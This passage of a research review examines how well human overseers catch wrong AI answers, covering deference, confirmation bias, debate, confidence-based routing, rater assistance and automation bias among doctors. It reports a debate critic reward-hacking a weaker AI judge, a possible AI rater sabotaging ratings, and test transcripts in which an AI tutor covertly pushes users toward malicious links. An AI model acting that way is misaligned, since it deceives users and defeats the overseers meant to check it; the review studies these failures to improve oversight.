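The 38% catch rate may overstate how well participants detected wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of the successful conversations and found that in 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer, so the participant only had to agree. In four others, participants seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and in six they had learned nothing useful. One participant had broken the rules by asking an outside source, and another already knew the answer. That leaves 40 conversations, or 21% of the wrong answers, in which participants caught the model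 contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The wrongful rejection rate is also uncertain, because the model may have switched from a right answer to a wrong one during some conversations.

The same participants would have fewer contradictions to find in a more consistent model, such as GPT-5, which never conceded in the study by Jones and colleagues.

Using their own knowledge would not have helped these participants much either. A score of 55% on two-option questions means they knew about 10% of the answers, so even using that knowledge perfectly would have added only about 2.5 points to the model's 75%. They also couldn't reliably tell when they knew an answer. When they said they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time.

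Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were right more often than the others on questions the model had got wrong, which suggests that the arguments helped them resist its errors. But their overall advantage, 73% right compared with 69%, wasn't significant, and only the participants who hadn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the groups on the model's wrong answers, and there were only 96 of these in each group, so that result needs repeating.

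Reading both arguments also made people generally less inclined to move toward the model's answer. Because the model was usually right, this made their probability estimates less accurate than those of the other group, who trusted it more.

### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues was closer to a reviewer's work. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each judged 48 questions in the same four subjects. For each question, they read a fixed answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They estimated the probability that each answer was right before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

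About half of the participants also received research guidance, a list from GPT-4 of six questions to look into. For a Lojban translation, for example, one question was whether a particular word meant "cry" or "scream".

The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Scores varied so little between people that a true benefit of more than about one point is unlikely. Among the first 67 participants, guidance lowered accuracy slightly, from 74% to 72%. This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer and could stop researching early. So much else differed between the two groups that the bonus may not be the reason.

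The suggestions were often poor. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to rate them for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong. On average, the experts thought only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. This may be because a model that fails to detect its own mistake is also unlikely to suggest the right place to look for it.

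Participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total and ended up slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. As in the first experiment, they moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, but the difference was too small to make up for the right answers they rejected.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Because the group was small and its scores varied widely, the true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, so GPT-4's answers might have helped people considerably or held them back. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

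The spread of the scores is more informative than the average. The standard deviation was about six questions out of 48 without GPT-4 and only about two with it. In the small group without GPT-4, the two best people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer first seems to have made people's scores more alike, as deference would. It may have helped some weak researchers while keeping good ones from finding the model's mistakes.

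Both experiments used models from 2023, two-option questions and judges without expert training. Expert judges would probably catch more errors. But a current model may make fewer errors, and judges would then have to perform much better to meet the break-even rule.

### Confirmation bias in checking

Most worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading its reasoning, and more confident still after 20 minutes of research that was supposed to test those answers. This happened with and without the research guidance.

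Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation. Participants could start out believing that the model is probably right because of automation bias, then keep that belief during their research because of confirmation bias. Their own accounts fit this. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another researched the AI's own suggestions and found that the results matched its answer.

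An overseer can reasonably trust an answer more after finding nothing against it, if a search would often expose a wrong one. But if she gives each finding the right weight, her research shouldn't raise her average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose she starts out 75% sure of every answer, and her research turns up a contradiction for 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. She should become 83% sure when she finds nothing and 27% sure when she finds a contradiction. Her average confidence in wrong answers then falls from 75% to 60%. With less effective research, it would fall by less.

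So either participants gave too much weight to finding nothing, or what they found favoured the wrong answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It included only 12 wrong answers, so misleading material about a few of them could have had a large effect.

Research on false news shows that search results can mislead people in this way. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged news articles. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to call a false article true. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true.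 Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false or misleading.

In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what Google showed people and found the effect mainly among those who got low-quality results. But searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search than before it.

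Poor results can also come from the person's own search terms. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes work by Leung and Urminsky showing that people often phrase searches around what they already suspect, searching for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and don't notice that this skews the results. An overseer who takes her search terms from the AI system's answer could make the same mistake, and this might be more likely if the system also wrote the research questions.

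People may also give agreement too much weight when the first opinion is their own. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for described symptoms and then heard an AI recommendation. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed with them but barely changed when it disagreed, even though they switched diagnosis in 45.7% of those cases. The researchers scripted the recommendations and didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people became too confident. The paper also describes a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists did become too confident. When an AI system repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, it reinforced the mistake.

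This means an employer can't safely assume an answer is right because an overseer researched it. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on a wrong answer may approve it more confidently than one who spent two minutes, and her report would make the answer look better supported.

### Implicit consultancy

Hiding the AI system's answer until the overseer has formed her own view might avoid this problem, but she may be able to guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues call the result implicit consultancy. Before any method of oversight begins, an overseer who knows or thinks she knows what the system would answer is already influenced as if the system had argued for that answer.

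Suppose an overseer is undecided about an answer and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Her confidence in the answer should fall from 50% to 20%, so she rejects it. If she knows the answer comes from a system she considers 95% reliable, the same evidence should lower her confidence only to 83%, so she approves it. An experiment with undecided judges could therefore make a method look more effective than it would be with overseers who know which answer the system gave.

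Approving the answer is reasonable if the system is right 95% of the time on questions like this one. But overseers may extend that trust to questions where the system hasn't proved reliable. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone who has to judge whether a powerful model's claim to share human goals is true. She may know that the model is excellent at law and medicine, and her employer may hope for a favourable result. She can't infer much about the model's goals from either fact, but both could incline her to believe the claim before she has looked at any evidence.

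They recommend testing oversight methods on judges who have already seen the system's preferred answer, and comparing the results with open consultancy. They also suggest checking whether a method beats accepting everything the system says. As of the paper's 2026 version, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method had outperformed open consultancy with a leading model. Most earlier comparisons had used ordinary consultancy, where deference is no better than guessing. When the advisor is usually right, deference is the baseline a method must beat, and participants in both of their experiments did no better than that baseline.

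## Procedures meant to help overseers reject wrong advice

An overseer who scores no better than if she had accepted every answer needs help telling wrong answers from right ones. Researchers have tried several procedures, such as having a second AI system argue against the first. Her accuracy can rise simply because she accepts more answers, so changes in her catch rate and wrongful rejection rate are a better test of each procedure.

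### Two advisors instead of one

A second AI system arguing against the warfarin answer could have pointed out that fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, giving the reviewer a specific claim to look up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. According to Carro and colleagues, its core premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In early experiments, debate helped judges more consistently when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges answered questions about a hidden story more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the errors in the consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models also helped judges who couldn't see the text,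 especially when the debaters were more persuasive. On tasks without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on questions about which people have strong beliefs. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Participants gave a first answer, then questioned GPT-4o for three rounds. The model had reference sources to cite. In debate, two copies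 argued opposite sides, while in consultancy one copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. In the study by Carro and colleagues, which used claims about little-known science and technology, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate but didn't improve among the 80 who questioned a consultant.

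The table shows how often people changed their first answers. For the COVID-19 study it covers only participants with mainstream views.

| | Right first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 13% | 43% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Science and technology, debate | 11% | 35% |

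Debate and consultancy corrected people's mistakes about equally often, but far fewer people abandoned a right answer with debate. A single advisor arguing for a wrong answer can talk people out of what they know, and an opponent seems to prevent much of this. Debate's advantage was smaller among sceptical participants, who improved with both procedures. Their final accuracy was 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

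The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is weaker evidence that the debate helped than it seems, because guessing would also have raised accuracy, to about 50%. People started below 50% because about half of them held a mistaken general belief that made the false statement seem right. Only 20% of that half answered correctly before the debate, and 44% did afterwards. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The stronger evidence is that 19 people switched to the right answer and only four switched away from it, which random guessing wouldn't produce.

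AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. That can't explain why debate made Gemma less accurate, but Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Results from AI judges are therefore an uncertain guide to how people would do.

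Combining several people's verdicts also helped. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussing the question with others after the debate brought no further improvement.

### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

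Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so we can calculate a catch rate, the share of wrong advice that participants rejected. Before the conversation, participants' own answers disagreed with 61% of the wrong advice and 38% of the right advice. Afterwards, they rejected 37% of the wrong advice and 16% of the right advice. The consultant had made them much more accepting of advice in general, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell wrong advice from right, rose only slightly, from about 0.6 to 0.7.

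In debate, we can treat either debater as the system under review. A judge who picks the right side 70% of the time then has a catch rate of 70% and a wrongful rejection rate of 30%. That gives a sensitivity of about 1.1, up from 0.7 before the debate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they also no longer tended to accept what the advisor said.

Losing that tendency helps when the advisor is wrong half the time, as in the usual form of consultancy, but hurts when the advisor is usually right. The next table assumes that the judges' catch rates and wrongful rejection rates do not change with the advisor's accuracy.

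| Advisor's accuracy | Accepting everything | Consultancy judges | Debate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate clearly does best in the first row and worst in the third. Real judges who knew that the advisor was right 90% of the time would probably adapt by siding more often with the debater defending its answer. Still, debate's advantage over a consultant that is wrong half the time is only weak evidence that debate would improve on a good system's own answers.

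*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used open consultancy, a harder baseline, in an experiment with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI system wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic first decided whether it agreed with the solution and then argued for its view, so neither system had to defend an answer it judged incorrect.

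In three of the five pairings of systems and judges, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about the same share of right solutions as before, so it had become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was hardly better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one independent critique may be enough.

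An independent critique would be easy to give a human overseer as well. However, critics sometimes invent problems, and an objection to the warfarin answer would hardly help an overseer who can't check it.

### Debate during training

Debate could also change what an AI system learns from its judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using approval from a weaker AI judge as the reward. Without a critic, the judge approved more solutions over time while the share of correct ones fell.

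In the debate version, the same model played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. If a share r of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without the critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Accuracy also didn't fall after the peak as training continued, which matters because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

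The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections, a tactic that can also sway human raters, and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words.

### Sending people only the doubtful answers

An overseer doesn't have to review every answer. With confidence-based routing, people review only the answers about which the AI system is least confident, and the system's other answers stand. The benefit depends on how good people are at those particular questions:

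gain over the AI alone = share of answers sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those answers)

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence, took the most common rating as its answer and used the share of runs that gave that rating as its confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Majority votes among human raters, who did their own online research, were right on 80.6%.

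On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the human votes for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Routing makes the break-even rule easier to meet. To improve on the fact-checker, an overseer would have had to reject wrong ratings about seven times as often as right ones on the whole set, but only 1.5 times as often on the doubtful sentences. In a later round, individual raters working without help disagreed with 61.5% of the fact-checker's wrong ratings on these doubtful sentences and 28.7% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.1.

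The drawback is that nobody reviews the errors the fact-checker makes confidently. It made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were on the doubtful sentences. The human raters could not have caught the other 125 or so, however good they were.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind give reasons besides accuracy for combining human and AI raters. They argue that a system trained to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses may not fool people, whose weaknesses are different. They also think people must remain involved because human values change and because a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. These arguments could hold even if people were less accurate than the AI on every kind of question. The experiment doesn't test any of them, since it measures only agreement with labels from high-quality human raters.

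### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Raters can also get help from an AI assistant, an approach called rater assistance. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) explained that average accuracy can hide a problem, because an assistant may make raters more accurate overall but less accurate than they would have been alone when the assistant is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer every time, which would remove the benefit of having them.

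Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of such an assistant, each with a different group of raters. Some groups saw only the fact-checker's search results, some also saw the quotations it had selected, and others saw its reasoning, verdicts or confidence as well. On the doubtful sentences, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the fact-checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, even though they had read several warnings that the information might be misleading.

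The best version showed search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict. With it, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right. When the fact-checker was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, barely more than the 61.5% without help, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Raters did get better at telling the fact-checker's right ratings from its wrong ones (sensitivity rose from roughly 0.9 to 1.2), but mainly because they disagreed with fewer of the right ones.

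The researchers then collected more ratings with this version and used majority votes for the doubtful sentences. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for accepting all of the fact-checker's ratings. Part of the gain came from having several raters per sentence. A single rater with the same help was right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, which would have given an overall accuracy of about 90%. Few experiments with realistic tasks show people improving on an AI system that is more accurate than they are.

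One group saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This short form of debate made no clear difference, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. Unlike the participants in the COVID-19 study, these raters couldn't ask questions, and neither report responded to the other. The raters may have ignored both reports.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared over time. In a third round of experiments with the same pool of raters, people working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer helped raters on the doubtful sentences, and adding the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers attribute this to practice, which is plausible, but other things may also have changed between rounds. An assistant that helps new reviewers may not still help them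 months later.

### Routing on a wider range of questions

Fact-checking may be unusually well suited to routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required expert knowledge, web research, puzzle-solving or reading a long text. Others were about whether an AI system in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. At least three people also answered each question, from a pool of 420 without specialist training.

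The researchers dropped 300 questions that the model almost always got right. They used 40% of the rest to choose confidence thresholds and the remaining 952 to test them. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and human majorities were right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. The study was far too small for anyone to distinguish such a gain from chance.

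Routing could not have improved accuracy much, because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. Those questions were also hard to find. On a test set of 122 questions chosen because the model was unsure, human majorities were right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. Jain and colleagues' raters had beaten the fact-checker where it was unsure, but here the questions that were hard for the model were also hard for people.

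For the suspicious transcripts, the model's confidence was as uninformative as Clara's constant 80%, with an AUC of about 0.5.

The kind of question might be a better guide than confidence to whether the person or the model is right. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get users to do something unsafe. People noticed attempts to get a researcher's email address that the model reviewing the transcripts missed, while the model noticed suspicious links that people missed. Xu and colleagues suggest assigning each kind of threat to whichever is better at spotting it. But they found this pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it needs testing on new transcripts.

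### Showing two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the model was unsure about. One group saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised the average participant's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came on questions where the model's main answer was right, with accuracy rising from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the main answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people adopted correct suggestions without getting better at overriding wrong ones. But the two improvements differ by only about 12 points, and with so few questions, that difference could also be due to chance.

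Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29% of the time, probably in part because many of these questions had several options or required a written answer.

People given two suggestions often settled on the first and discounted the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, a wrong suggestion seemed to tempt people to skip work that would have led to the right answer. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing people to the relevant part of a long story.

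### Splitting up the question

Another group of participants used a procedure called subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, and gave an answer and a confidence score for each. Participants had to answer the subtasks for which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

The table compares majority votes on the questions about which the model was unsure. The last row combines three sets of transcripts.

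| Questions | Number | People alone | Model alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Suspicious transcripts | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

Each row covers few questions, and the 18% on specialist questions represents only two correct answers. But the pattern makes sense. A web research question might ask for a politician who took office in the same year as two other events, and people can look up each fact separately. The science questions required several pieces of expert reasoning at once, and the model sometimes answered every subtask confidently but still got the final answer wrong. On the long stories, people received almost no subtasks, so human judgement contributed little to the improvement over people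 working alone.

The result for suspicious transcripts is the most relevant to oversight. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the transcript into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and ground cover. None of the subtasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Better instructions might fix this failure, but the overseer would still depend on an AI system to decide which questions she can ask.

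Zhang and colleagues describe a way of splitting up the check that doesn't depend on the AI system's choices. Suppose a reviewer makes n small checks and accepts an answer only if it passes all of them. If a wrong answer passes each check with probability at most q, and a right answer passes with probability s, then

catch rate ≥ 1 − qⁿ

wrongful rejection rate = 1 − sⁿ

if s is the same for every check and the reviewer's mistakes on right answers are independent. For example, a randomised test called Freivalds' check can verify the product of two large tables of numbers without repeating the whole multiplication. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time. Five tests therefore catch at least 97% of wrong products. If the reviewer makes a slip that fails a right product in 1% of tests, she will reject 4.9% of right products. More tests would catch more errors, but each one is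 another opportunity for a slip.

This would be excellent discrimination, but the calculation assumes that the reviewer never accepts a wrong product by mistake, and nobody has measured how reliably people do such checks. The method also needs tests with a known chance of exposing an error, and few everyday questions have such tests. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Their judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

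### Answering before seeing the advice

The simplest procedure is to have the overseer commit to an answer before she sees the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance is often a sensible way to save effort. An overseer who has already worked out her own answer saves less effort by deferring to the system.

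Several newer experiments had everyone answer before getting advice, so they can't measure the effect of answering first, but they do show how often people still accept wrong advice. In the consultancy sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, people who had answered correctly and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong side kept their answer only 49% of the time. People who had started with the same wrong answer the consultant argued for corrected it 19% of the time.

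An overseer's own answer therefore protects her mainly when it is right. An overseer who guesses on two-option questions will be right half the time, so at these rates she would catch about 34% of wrong answers and reject about 18% of right ones. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, but still became more confident in its errors.

Committing to an answer can also make people reject good advice. Xu and colleagues found that, on some long-text questions, people seemed to form a firm opinion on first reading and then overrode a correct suggestion. Other prompts to think carefully can have the same effect. According to Jain and colleagues, contrastive explanations, which set out the case for more than one answer, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern when participants read arguments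 for both answers.

Asking for a first answer also gives an employer a record of what the overseer thought before the system influenced her. Once the right answers are known, the employer can use that record to check how often she and the system make the same mistakes.

### Comparing the procedures

The table shows how often judges ended up with the right answer when the AI was wrong and when it was right. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the comparison group. The experiments used different questions, so changes within a row matter more than differences between rows.

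| Procedure | Experiment | Judge right when AI is wrong | Judge right when AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate instead of assigned consultancy | Rahman and colleagues | 37% → 70% | 84% → 70% |
| Critic added to open consultancy | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI judges only | Up 7–10 points in three of five pairings | About the same |
| Routing by confidence | Jain and colleagues | People review 47% of errors | People review 10% of right answers |
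| Evidence without a verdict | Jain and colleagues | 61.5% → 64.0%, could be chance | 71.3% → 79.3% |
| Evidence with reasoning and verdict | Jain and colleagues | Lower than without help | 71.3% → 86% |
| Two candidate answers | Xu and colleagues | 19.3% → 24.6%, could be chance | 43.5% → 60.9% |
| Subtasks | Xu and colleagues | 19.3% → 20.5%, could be chance | 43.5% → 35.8%, could be chance |
| Answering first | Buçinca and colleagues | Less over-reliance | May fall if the first answer is wrong |

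Of the procedures with figures for human judges, only debate clearly helped people reject wrong answers, and they also rejected more right ones. Suppose an advisor is right 95% of the time and the rates in the first row apply. Debate then results in less total harm than either consultancy or accepting everything if a missed error is more than about eight times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If it is more than about 45 times as harmful, rejecting everything is better still. Missed errors in answers like the one about warfarin could well be that harmful, and the hospital might then do best to have a pharmacist check all such answers.

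## Whether the laboratory findings carry over to real overseers

A pharmacist differs from most participants in these experiments, who were students or people recruited online with little knowledge of the questions and little to lose. Whether their results apply to professional overseers depends on an argument with four premises:

1. People's reliance on advice follows how good it seems more than whether it is correct.
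2. More capable AI systems seem better.
3. As AI systems improve, people's ability to spot the remaining errors doesn't keep pace.
4. Overseers rarely find out the right answers to hard questions.

If all four are true, overseers will accept a growing share of the errors AI systems still make. The total number of accepted errors could still fall. Suppose a system improves from 100 errors per 1,000 answers to 20, while the overseer's catch rate falls from 50% to 10%. She then accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 50, but she also catches only two instead of 50, so safety depends almost entirely on the system.

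### Advice that looks right

Doctors can give an algorithm's estimate more weight than students give a stranger's. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 general practitioners in the UK to estimate the chance that hypothetical patients had bowel cancer. The doctors then saw a real risk calculator's estimate and could revise their own. Their average weight of advice was 0.54, compared with 0.39 in the meta-analysis of mostly non-professional judges. They ignored the advice in 29% of cases and adopted it completely in 27%.

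That experiment included no deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether doctors reject bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined this more directly. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again.

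The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its advice. When the system was wrong, the doctors' first answers had been right 52% of the time, but their final answers were right only 34%.

Much depended on whether a doctor thought that at least one source supported the system's answer.

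| | Source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, system right: adopted its answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Doctor right at first, system wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

It's reasonable to trust an answer more when a source supports it, because the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But a source can still seem to support the wrong answers that an overseer needs to catch. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The true effect of the citations could be smaller than it appears, because doctors who already doubted their own answers may have read the source more generously.

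The format of the advice also affected how often people followed it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases, most of which came with a diagnosis from GPT-4. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 25–31% of the time if they saw little or no explanation, and 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning. If they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. GPT-4 made somewhat different mistakes in each format, which may account for part of the gap. Whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis.

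Experts respond to correctness when they can see the answer for themselves. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI system in 86 cases and were right in 76. This count leaves out any AI mistakes that most of the radiologists accepted, but it shows that the first premise is too strong as a general rule. The premise fits best when the overseer has to judge an answer by its sources, format or tone.

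### When the AI is deliberately wrong

Some researchers have planted errors in the advice to see whether doctors notice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

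| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. One reason may be that people look less carefully once a system has marked a case as clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists spent less time on cancer cases that the AI had wrongly marked as clear. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

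In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained in how language models fail still did worse when the model's advice contained errors. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors gave the right top diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors didn't affect performance on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

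Reading a scan correctly doesn't guarantee the right decision either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading AI estimates of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

In the mammography and Pakistan trials, the AI was wrong in 30–50% of the cases that could contain errors. A hospital is very unlikely to use a system that is wrong so often. Frequent errors also give doctors more reason to be suspicious, so when errors are rarer, doctors could catch a smaller share of them than these trials suggest. On the other hand, no patient was at risk in the trials, and doctors may check more carefully when one is.

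### Higher stakes

A Norwegian television show offers some evidence on whether people become more cautious when they have more to lose. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, studied 49 contestants who estimated quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. To win a round, a contestant had to come closer than the average of the viewers playing at home. Contestants could win up to about $10,000. Three times per show, they could ask for an estimate from their family or friends, celebrities, or players in their hometown.

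Contestants mostly waited to ask for advice until the late rounds, when more money was at stake. Their average weight of advice was 0.58, higher than in almost any laboratory study. Among contestants who took advice in the final round, the amount at stake had no detectable relationship with the weight of advice, though with only 39 contestants the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

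The advice hardly improved the contestants' estimates. Contestant and advisor erred in the same direction 117 times out of 147, so even a simple average of their estimates would have helped very little. High stakes can make people want a second opinion without making it more independent of their own.

The contestants were on television beside some of their advisors, and nobody would have blamed them for following bad advice. An overseer who is liable for missed errors might reject more answers, including correct ones. Still, the results from both the doctors and the contestants suggest that ordinary laboratory studies underestimate how much weight people give advice on important decisions.

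### Whether better systems seem better

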